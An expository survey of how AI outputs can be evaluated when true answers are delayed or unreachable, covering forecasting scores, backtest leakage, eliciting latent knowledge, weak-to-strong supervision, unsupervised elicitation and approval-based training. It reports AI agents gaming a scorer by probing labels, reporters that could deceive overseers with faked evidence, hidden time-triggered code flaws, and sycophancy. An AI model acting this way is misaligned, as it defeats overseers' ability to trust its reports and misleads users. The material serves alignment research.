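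Researchers can rarely establish that a surrogate, such as cholesterol, fully captures a treatment's effect on the outcome, such as heart deaths. They therefore check whether, in past trials that measured both, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on the outcome. Suppose researchers estimate from these trials that each 1% cut in cholesterol prevents 0.5% of heart deaths, give or take 8 percentage points for any new treatment. They could then confidently predict that a diet prevents deaths only if it cuts cholesterol by more than 16%. Statisticians call this minimum the *surrogate threshold effect*.

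Many surrogates in use fall short of this. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with the effect on survival. At 0.7, a surrogate explains about half of the variation in that effect between trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 decisions by NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments. Of the 37 surrogates in those decisions, 11 had support from randomised trials, 7 from observational studies and 12 from clinical opinion only. The other 7 had no stated evidence.

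A surrogate that works for one drug may also fail for another. Manyara and colleagues describe a trial in which the cancer drug venetoclax delayed the progression of patients' cancer but was associated with more deaths. The researchers caught this because they kept recording deaths while using progression, the faster measure, as their main result.

Anyone who relies on a proxy assumes that a new action affects the late result through the proxy in the same way past actions did. This is especially risky when a developer trains an AI system to improve the proxy, because the system may find actions unlike any in the trials that supported the proxy.

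### Shorter questions within a long one

An overseer can also ask about intermediate events. Suppose an AI system estimates a 70% chance that a company wins a licence within a year, a 60% chance that the investment doubles in ten years if the company gets the licence, and a 10% chance that it doubles otherwise. Its overall forecast that the investment doubles is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%.

A year later, the licensing decision tests the 70% estimate, and many such decisions would show whether the system judges licences well. But they don't test the 60% and 10% figures, which link the licence to the final return. The method assumes that those figures are right, or at least that a system good at short-term questions is also good at long-term ones.

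In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in training. A model trained on past events learns what happened, which can give away the answers to other questions from the same period. Training on events in date order avoids this, but they warn that it only teaches the model to predict a short way ahead.

### Scoring probabilities

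A forecast of 60% isn't wrong when the event fails to happen, so overseers need a way to score probabilities. The *Brier score* is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p = q. A score like this, under which a model does best by stating its true belief, is called *proper*. If the reward instead depends only on whether the model picked the right side, a model that believes 60% gets the same reward for stating 99%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that such a reward will produce overconfident models.

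Developers already train on real outcomes in this way. *FutureWorld* uses the negative Brier score as the reward, and its agents' predictions improved over successive days of training. *Future-as-Label* (2026), from the company Lightning Rod Labs, trains models on events once they resolve and reports large gains in accuracy and calibration (how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies). Nobody has to grade the reasoning, but the training needs many events that have already resolved.

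*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier work improved Brier scores by 5–10%, and warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. One possible reason is that the model memorises the outcomes in its training set, and extreme forecasts score best on outcomes it has memorised.

Proper scoring doesn't shorten the wait for results, and it only partly reduces the noise. If events happen 60% of the time, it takes about 770 forecasts to show that a forecaster who says 60% is better than one who always says 50%. If events happen 90% of the time and the forecaster says 90%, about 33 forecasts are enough. Scoring therefore works best on questions where a good forecaster can be confident.

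An average score can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and guesses on the rest scores 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of rare events who does modestly better than guessing on the even-odds questions scores about 0.1, and lower scores are better. An overseer who cares most about rare disasters should score those questions separately. Applying any such score to a ten-year forecast also assumes that a system that forecasts well on questions that resolve quickly will do as well on slow ones.

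### Replaying old cases

An overseer can avoid a ten-year wait by giving the AI system a decision from 2016, with only the information people had then, and comparing its answer with what happened. This method, called *backtesting*, assumes that old cases resemble new ones and that no later information reaches the system. *Leakage*, when later information does reach the system, can happen in several ways.

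The wording or choice of a question can reveal its answer. If a replay asks whether a company will go bankrupt before 2040, and someone has already recorded the answer, that answer must be yes, because a no would not be certain until 2040. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same reason. Companies that shut down also get less news coverage afterwards, so questions written from later news leave out many failures.

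Old records can change too. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures. Searches limited to old pages sometimes return updated versions. Later events can also raise the ranking of pages that really are old. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed a virology institute that became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

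The model may also remember the outcome from its training data. Developers usually check for this by comparing scores on events from before and after the *training cutoff*, the date when the training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised, and four still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. Models legitimately know more about the months near their cutoff, so a drop in scores on later events doesn't by itself show that a model remembered the earlier outcomes.

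Even a little leakage can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that later happened, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

To test how well leakage can be measured, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, except that one copy's text included the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions and the other's had them removed. One document per question stating the outcome improved the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

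Measuring leakage in a real model requires a reference, such as a similar model whose training data end before the events. Zhang and Stadie used models from other companies as references and found no significant leakage in four leading models, though their tests could only reliably detect effects of about 0.05 to 0.11. They also compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made in real time, and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. This may overstate the leakage, since the same kind of estimate was about twice the true figure in their experiment with two copies.

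Ten-year forecasts are especially hard to test on past questions. If the outcome came before the model's training cutoff, the training data may contain it. If it came just after, the data covers most of the ten years, so the test measures a forecast of a few months. A model trained only on text from before 2016 would avoid both problems, but it would be too outdated to stand in for a current one. For investment, *The New Quant* (2025) recommends filtering training data by date and requiring the model to cite evidence published before the decision. It also recommends including realistic trading costs, since forecasts may not be right often enough to cover them.

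### Judging the process

An overseer can also judge how a system reached its answer. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks the reasoning behind a model's forecast into separate claims and checks whether each relies on information from after the permitted date. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work, because models can't reliably tell when they learned something, so a program admits only the claims that pass the check. This catches the use of later information without needing a new outcome, but a forecast that uses only permitted evidence can still be foolish.

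Judging the process makes credit easier to assign, because the overseer can mark each step. It also reduces noise, because a sound decision isn't marked down for bad luck. But it assumes that the overseer knows which steps lead to good results. Before 1989, a doctor who carefully monitored extra heartbeats and chose the drug that best suppressed them would have earned full marks, but a trial that year found that two of these drugs increased deaths among patients who had had heart attacks.

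Overseers can use late outcomes to test the marking scheme itself. An investor could record a process score for every decision and, ten years later, compare the success rates of high-scoring and low-scoring investments. If the true rates were 60% and 50%, the investor would need about 390 resolved investments in each group to show the difference, because both rates have to be estimated.

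## What can be done when a right answer exists but no evaluator can reach it?

A question's right answer can be out of reach for at least four reasons, and a method that helps with one may be useless for another. Waiting helps when the answer depends on a ten-year diet trial, but no future result will show what killed a patient who died in 1840 without records.

### Four ways an answer can be out of reach

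Sometimes the evidence is gone, as with the death of 1840. If no trace survives, the loss is permanent, but nobody can be sure that every trace is gone.

Other facts are private to one mind or one machine. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, an essay on the economics of contracts, explains that an insurer can sell cover against rain because a court can establish whether it rained, but only the customer can tell whether they feel discouraged. Similarly, an AI system may compute something that never appears in its output. These facts may not stay private. The essay mentions that mind-reading technology might reveal what people feel, and researchers can already read every number inside a neural network, though they often can't tell what the numbers mean.

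Some questions ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If a patient took a drug and died, nobody can ever observe what would have happened to that patient without it, although a trial can estimate the drug's average effect on many patients. With computers, the alternative can be observed, because an engineer can restore a chess program to an earlier position and see how the game goes after a different move.

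Finally, an answer may lie beyond the evaluator's understanding. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People can see all the code but can't tell whether it is safe to run. More time, training or better tools may remove this obstacle, though perhaps not before someone has to decide.

When a fact is private or too hard to understand, some person or machine may already have the answer, and the problem is to extract it. When the evidence is gone, or the question is about what would have happened otherwise, nobody has the answer, and the most an AI system can give is a well-founded probability. Most of the research below is about the first case.

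### The diamond in the vault

Latent knowledge is present in a system but not shown in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the extraction problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's doors, locks and other machinery, which are too complicated for the owner to operate.

The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and generates the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program picks the actions whose predicted footage should get the best rating.

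But some actions produce good footage without keeping the diamond safe. A thief could leave a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. To predict correctly that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor must represent the hacking somewhere in its calculations, so the information the owner needs is inside the system. Adding cameras would make deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways around the cameras.

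One proposal is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple situations where people can be sure of the answer, such as clumsy break-ins where any tampering is obvious. They would then rely on it in situations that people can't judge.

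### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* reports what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe.

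| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it after visibly covering the camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Let t(x) be the true answer in situation x, and h(x) the answer a person would give. Developers can train only on situations where people are reliable, meaning h(x) = t(x). The translator answers t(x) and the simulator answers h(x), so they get the same score in every training situation, and adding more situations of this kind would not separate them. The two reporters differ only in the last row, where nobody can supply the correct label.

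Human mistakes make this worse. If people mislabel one training situation in a hundred, the simulator copies their mistakes and matches every label, while the translator matches 99% of the labels, so training favours the simulator.

The score doesn't fully determine what a network learns. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating is the most natural way for the reporter to answer, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening. They also consider ways to push training towards honest reporters, but find a counterexample to each. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often.

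Other proposals try to reward something the simulator can't do. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter might earn that reward by letting some irrelevant hidden detail, such as the temperature in the vault, change its answers. The organisation's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* concentrates on the narrower goal of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from predictions in which it only appears to.

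### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Since nobody can yet test how people would supervise a system that far exceeds them, Burns and colleagues replaced the people with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gives the *strong ceiling*. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

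PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the bad labels.

The large models almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, large models recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisors were closer to them in size. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

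Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective to strengthen the large model's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did not help on every task.

The method assumes that the large model already represents the right concept, so the weak labels only have to identify it. But the training target is the supervisor's answer, mistakes included. With unlimited data, a model that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero, which is the human simulator again. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the large model began to learn the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025)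 similarly concludes in theory that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and training too long on its labels.

The highest PGR in recent work came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

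The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scorer that held the correct labels, which no one would have for a truly inaccessible fact. Some agents exploited the scorer. An agent could change its answer to one test question and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. Agents also picked lucky random seeds, and on a coding test they ran the programs instead of using the weak labels. One of their best methods carried over to new mathematics and coding data. But when the researchers tried another successful method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

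### Looking for consistent answers

Other methods drop the supervisor and use logic. If a model represents one answer to a yes-or-no question as true, it should represent the opposite answer as false. *Contrast-Consistent Search* looks for this pattern with a *probe*, a simple formula that turns a network's internal numbers into a probability. Researchers feed the model each question twice, once ending in "yes" and once in "no", and adjust the probe to minimise

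(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The loss can be computed without anyone supplying a correct answer. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and its second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

But properties other than truth also switch when the answer does. Suppose each question comes with a remark about which answer Alice prefers. A probe that detects agreement with Alice gives 1 to her answer and 0 to the other, for a perfect loss of zero. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 consistent sets of answers, and only one of them is correct throughout. The set in which every answer is wrong is just as consistent as the correct one, so consistency doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023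 that such probes can detect a character's opinion instead of the truth.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to overcome this objection with a method called *Internal Coherence Maximization*, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels that a *pretrained* model, one trained only to predict text, finds easy to infer from one another. The score of a set is

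U = α × P − I.

To get P, the program hides each label in turn, has the model estimate that label's probability from all the others, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

The search starts from a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. At each step, the program picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. To avoid getting stuck on an early mistake, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on.

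Llama models trained on the resulting labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. Their accuracy was 77.0% compared with 78.1% on checking school mathematics, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result matters because a method that only picked up popular opinion should do badly on those questions.

Telling which of two blog posts a man had written was the task closest to testing a fact that people can't reach. Five human annotators averaged 60%, and the model reached about 80% with or without correct labels. The researchers also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet on preference labels that ICM had produced. It scored about as well as one trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, though another Claude model judged those results.

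ICM assumes that the concept is already prominent in the pretrained model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model linked good poems with the sun. The same limit applies to any private fact that left no trace in the model's training data.

Mutual predictability rules out random labels but not every wrong concept. Take the claims 5 + 3 = 8, 5 + 3 = 9, 6 + 7 = 12 and 6 + 7 = 13. One consistent set of labels marks the claims with totals 8 and 13 as true, while another marks those with 9 and 13 as true because it always picks the larger total. In a long list of such claims, each label would be easy to predict from the others under either rule, so ICM gives the right set only if correctness comes more naturally to the model than size.

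*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a preference for sets of answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. It argues on theoretical grounds that no other available starting point gives a better worst-case guarantee, because pretraining uses the largest sample of data. But the guarantee is only relative to other starting points, and coherence cannot remove a consistent error in the data.

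### A stress test of these methods

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests whether unsupervised elicitation methods still work under more realistic conditions. It includes methods that train on easy labelled questions and rely on that training generalising to hard ones, which is also how the vault's reporter would learn.

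One set of tests used data in which something other than truth stood out. The researchers altered mathematics problems by adding extra punctuation or a character who agreed with one of two solutions. They also used politicians' statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found whichever feature was most prominent, even when the prompt clearly asked for another. They sorted the politicians' statements well by leaning but poorly by accuracy.

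Other tests used unbalanced training data because most real computer commands, for example, are harmless. In one version, 99% of the training commands were safe, and in another, all of them were. A final test mixed mathematics with political value claims that a liberal or conservative might make. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the value claims.

No method did well reliably on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors, or training on easy questions and consistency together, helped only partly. The study is limited evidence against ICM because it used a substitute that needs less compute, and fairly small Llama models from 2024. Its political claims also have no right answer, unlike the death of 1840. But in both cases an overseer needs the model to give a low-confidence answer when it has no basis for a confident one.

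### When a second model is surprised

A model can be wrong and certain, and then its own uncertainty gives no warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the answer and measure how unlikely it finds each word. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives token i a probability of p_i, its surprise is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_i).

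For a one-token answer, the surprise is 1/p, where p is the probability the second model gives that answer. Suppose the first model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. If the second model gives "1942" a probability of 2%, the surprise is 50. If it gives the correct answer, "1941", a probability of 80%, the surprise for "1941" would be 1.25. Gorbett and Jana also test a variant that measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, regardless of what the first model wrote there.

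The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, averaged over pairs of models. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Dataset | Better of the two disagreement scores | First model's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.727 | 0.595 |
| TriviaQA, with a text to consult | 0.743 | 0.732 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.750 | 0.779 |
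| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.623 | 0.584 |

Disagreement was clearly better than the first model's own uncertainty only on MMLU. When models had to answer trivia from memory, which is the closest of the four tasks to a question without available evidence, the first model's uncertainty was the better guide. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers did much better on mathematics, reaching 0.898 among pairs of unequal models, but it takes more computation.

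The method assumes that the two models make different mistakes. For Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B on TriviaQA, whose accuracy differed by one point, the surprise score did worse than chance, at 0.42, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.847. On MMLU, a model of similar ability from another company was as useful a checker as a much stronger one. When the TriviaQA questions came with a text, a stronger checker helped. Gorbett and Jana did not test a checker weaker than the model it checks, as people would be. Two models trained on the same histories might both diagnose the patient of 1840 with typhoid with no evidence about him.

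### Asking people what others will say

*Peer prediction* gets information from people by rewarding each report according to other people's reports instead of the truth. Suppose half of all restaurants are good, and each diner forms the right impression 80% of the time. If one diner liked a restaurant, the probability that another did too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose both get a dollar when their ratings match. If the other diner is honest, telling the truth earns 68 cents on average and lying earns 32 cents.

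But two diners who always say "good" earn the full dollar. The organiser can prevent this by subtracting the rate at which ratings of *different* restaurants match. Always saying "good" then earns 1 − 1 = 0, and honesty earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. However, if both diners praise exactly the restaurants whose names begin with A to M, and half the names do, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. As with consistent probes, the diners can use any shared feature. The scheme works only if the truth is the easiest thing for people to agree on. *What Info Is Verifiable?* makes the same point about witnesses, whose best strategy is sometimes to look and report, but who sometimes coordinate on what somebody wants to hear. Copies of one AI model could coordinate without communicating because they share the same tendencies.

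A related rule picks the answer that is more common than people expect. Suppose a pollster asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and also what share of people will say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but 60% of those polled say yes, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. On average, though, they expect 75% to say yes. "No" gets 40% of the votes when people expected only 25%, so the rule correctly picks "no" as the *surprisingly popular answer*.

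The rule works here because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others will say Philadelphia. If they expect 60% of respondents to say yes, and those who think Philadelphia is the capital expect 85% to say yes, the average forecast is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 85% = 75%. The informed minority can be identified because its members predict that most people will disagree with them.

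The rule works only if someone in the crowd has the information and the informed people understand the common mistake. It could help with a fact that only a few evaluators know. If nobody has evidence about the death of 1840, a surprisingly popular answer reflects only differences in people's guesses. The rule also can't reveal whether one person has a headache, since other people's forecasts contain no information about that.

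### Testing a method where experts secretly know

To test these methods, researchers need questions whose answers they can check afterwards. In *sandwiching*, they choose a task on which an AI system does better than the participants but worse than experts. For example, people with no medical training might answer medical questions using an AI system and an oversight method such as debate, without consulting doctors. Doctors then mark the answers, and the method succeeds if the participants come close to the doctors' standard. Burns and colleagues note that their experiments resemble this design, with a small model in place of the participants and correct labels in place of the experts.

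Success may still not carry over to questions that no expert can answer. As in the debates about COVID-19 claims, the models may have learned the answers in training. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage* and warn that knowledge no human has written down may be harder to extract. They also expect future models to predict human judgments well, and so to copy human errors more easily than their large models copied a small model's errors.

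Sandwiching also can't rule out a more capable human simulator. Doctors would catch a reporter that gives the answers an ordinary person would believe, but one that gives the answers a doctor would believe would pass every question and go wrong only where doctors do.

Developers also use the experts' marks to improve their methods. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct answers many times during development, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. If no one can answer a question, developers can't tell when a method needs adjusting.

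### Do outcomes make the answers reachable after all?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, points out that scientists have repeatedly solved this kind of problem, discovering truths with nobody who already knew the answer to check their work. Outcomes helped, because an idea that predicts an experiment's result or fixes a practical problem gains support even if nobody could have judged it in advance. Hubinger doesn't think outcomes explain all progress, since philosophy advances with almost no experiments. He also credits markets, which reward good ideas before their results arrive, and gives most weight to researchers who care about a problem, work on it for a long time and share what they find.

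His point is strongest when the evaluator can't understand the answer. People can count how many of a weather model's forecasts came true without following its calculations. But outcomes reveal only faults that have already had an effect. If someone hides a flaw in a million lines of code and sets it to take effect on a certain date, every run before then will look fine.

When the evidence is gone, we can test a method on other cases but can't check its answer to the question at hand. A historian could hide the death certificates of 500 patients, have an AI system infer each cause of death from the remaining records, and count the correct answers. If the system is right 70% of the time, the historian has some reason to give its answer about 1840 a similar probability. But patients who left no records were probably poorer than those who did, and may have died of different causes.

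Trials can estimate what would have happened under a different choice, but only as an average over many cases. The trial of heartbeat drugs suggests that the drugs caused about 34 deaths, but no one can say which patients would have lived without them.

Evaluators can sometimes test a fact they can't observe by checking its effects. A researcher can't feel a patient's headache but can test whether a drug reduces reports of headaches more than a placebo does. Researchers can also change the numbers they think represent a fact inside a program, rerun it and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. In the vault example, the owner can sometimes open the door and look at the pedestal. Inspections that contradict the footage would supply the missing training cases and distinguish the direct translator from a reporter that simulates people who only watch the screen. But they would not rule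 out a reporter that predicts what the owner will believe after the inspection. That reporter would be wrong if the thief had left a convincing fake.

Researchers who work in good faith can make progress without a checkable outcome, but overseers can't assume that a trained AI system is acting in good faith. Whether its reports are honest also depends on what happens inside the system, which overseers may be unable to check.

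## When does an evaluator's approval make an answer good?

An evaluator's approval can be evidence that an answer is good, or it can be what makes the answer good. A historian who accepts "typhoid" as the cause of a death in 1840 may be mistaken, because the cause doesn't depend on what the historian thinks, so the approval is only evidence. Someone who likes two sugars in their tea can hardly be mistaken about that, because the tea has no standard to meet beyond their liking it. AI developers collect both kinds of approval, often in a single score, and train models to get more of it.

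### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. If they love it because it is holy, they recognise a standard that doesn't depend on them. If their love makes it holy, its holiness can't have been their reason for loving it, and their choice seems arbitrary.

Whether approval makes an answer good depends on what the evaluator is judging. An inspector who approves a bridge because she believes its welds are sound is wrong if they aren't. Someone who picks blue paint for a bedroom needs no reason beyond liking it, so an arbitrary choice does no harm. The way people describe a reversal often shows which kind of judgment they made. An inspector who learns of a cracked weld would say she was wrong, while someone who tires of blue would say they had changed their mind.

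Even when a preference is the standard for a good answer, the signal a developer records is only evidence of that preference. People click a thumbs-up by accident or out of politeness, and many never click at all.

### A cake, a trial and a gamble

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls classifies cases by whether there is an independent standard for a fair result and whether a procedure is sure to meet it. Suppose five people want equal shares of a cake. If the person who cuts it takes the last piece, the cutter does best by cutting equally, since slices of 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16% would leave the cutter with 16% instead of 20%. Rawls calls this *perfect procedural justice*. The result depends on the cutter having a steady hand and wanting as much cake as possible.

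A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant only if they committed the crime. But no rules of evidence guarantee that result, so this is *imperfect procedural justice*. When people bet freely and don't cheat, no independent standard determines who should end up with the money, and whatever distribution results is fair. This is *pure procedural justice*.

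A bridge inspector's approval, like a trial verdict, can be wrong, because whether the bridge is safe doesn't depend on what the inspector decides. A patient's decision about whether another month of life is worth the side effects is closer to a fair gamble, where the result is right because of how it was reached.

Rawls adds that a pure procedure must actually be carried out for its result to count. Nobody may take $50 from a stranger just because the stranger could have lost it in a fair bet. This matters for AI because developers rarely ask the user about each answer during training. Instead, they use a *reward model*, a program trained on past ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. Its predictions may be good enough for choosing a font, but predicting that a patient would agree to an operation is different from getting the patient's consent.

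### When more approval means less quality

Let Q be an answer's quality and E the evaluator's error, so that approval is A = Q + E. Suppose a model writes many answers, and that Q and E vary around zero in a joint bell-shaped (normal) distribution. The expected quality of an answer with approval a is then

a × [Var(Q) + Cov(Q, E)] / Var(A).

Var measures how much a quantity varies. Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

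If Var(Q) is 1, Var(E) is 4 and Q and E are unrelated, the fraction is 1/5, so an answer with an approval of 5 has an expected quality of 1. Picking the answer with the highest approval still helps, although on average four-fifths of its apparent advantage is error.

Quality falls as approval rises only if Cov(Q, E) is below −Var(Q). With the same variances and a correlation of −0.6, the covariance is −1.2 and the fraction is about −0.08, so the answer with an approval of 5 is about 0.4 worse than average. This can happen when pleasing the evaluator leaves less room for what would make the answer good. For example, a short reply about a business plan may not have space both to praise the plan and to explain its main weakness.

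Suppose quality just is approval under the right conditions, and call that A\*. The approval a developer records is A = A\* + D, where D is the effect of any condition that fails. When all the conditions hold, D is zero and recorded approval equals quality. But training can raise A by raising D, for instance if the model learns to leave out a side effect that would discourage the patient.

### Conditions on approval

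The patient's choice counts only if the patient is *informed*, meaning they know roughly how likely the extra month is and how bad the nausea will be. The patient must also be *undeceived*. A leaflet may be enough for a patient who happens not to know these things. But if someone has deceived the patient, more information from the same person may not help, because that person has chosen what the patient believes.

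The choice must be *unpressured*, so it doesn't count if a son threatens never to visit again, or if a chatbot tries to make users feel guilty when they want to leave. It must also come at the *right time*. A patient may refuse treatment on the worst day of nausea and want it a week later, and neither answer is always the better guide. A hospital can ask again later, but an AI developer usually records a user's reaction seconds after the reply.

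Finally, approval must come from the right person, who isn't always the one asking. Only the user can say which tone they like, but users may be poor judges of answers about facts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that a model learns to agree with users more when the people who write the questions also rate the answers, because they tend to hold the mistaken beliefs their questions contain. Independent raters would reduce that problem, but they are the wrong people to judge a user's taste.

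Whether these conditions held is largely a question of fact. Hospital records can show what the doctor told the patient, so an overseer can check part of a judgment task without judging the choice. But deciding how much information is enough still takes judgment. We also can't define the right conditions as those that lead people to approve only of good things, because that definition relies on some other standard of goodness, and approval would only be evidence that something meets it.

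### Changing a preference and then satisfying it

Suppose a listener rates jazz 8 out of 10 and pop 5. A music service that pays less for pop gradually replaces jazz with pop, until the listener rates pop 9 and jazz 6. The service's average rating has risen from 8 to 9, and every rating is sincere, but by the listener's old tastes the music now deserves a 5.

Scoring the service by the listener's old tastes blocks this manipulation, but the same rule would give a bad score to a teacher who leads a pupil to love opera. Using the new tastes instead rewards any successful change of preference. A third option is to ask whether the listener would accept the change after learning how and why it happened. The teacher would probably pass this test and the music service would probably fail it, but the service may also have shaped the attitude that the listener brings to the question. An overseer can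 reduce that risk by using preferences people stated beforehand, or the reactions of people the system never dealt with, though this means ignoring some genuine changes of mind.

AI systems can shift judgments in this way through *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering people who need correction. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either affirmed them or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming system felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make repairs. In all three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, participants also rated the affirming system's replies as better and trusted it more.

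People therefore approved of these replies partly because of a judgment that the replies themselves had changed. The effect didn't depend on whether the reply sounded warm or whether participants believed that a person had written it. The experiments measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, so they don't show how many apologies the replies prevented. The comparison system didn't affirm people, and it may have made some of them less sure of themselves.

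### Can people be wrong about what is good for them?

*Response-dependent* accounts hold that a thing's value depends on how suitable people would respond to it in suitable conditions. They are often compared to the view that a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight. The tomato may look black under a green lamp, but it is still red, so such accounts allow for mistakes.

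In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume defines the standard of beauty as the joint verdict of practised and unprejudiced critics. But one of his stories suggests that critics detect something that was already there. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one notices leather and the other iron. Bystanders laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the tasters were right about the flavour, though it can't prove that the flavour made the wine worse.

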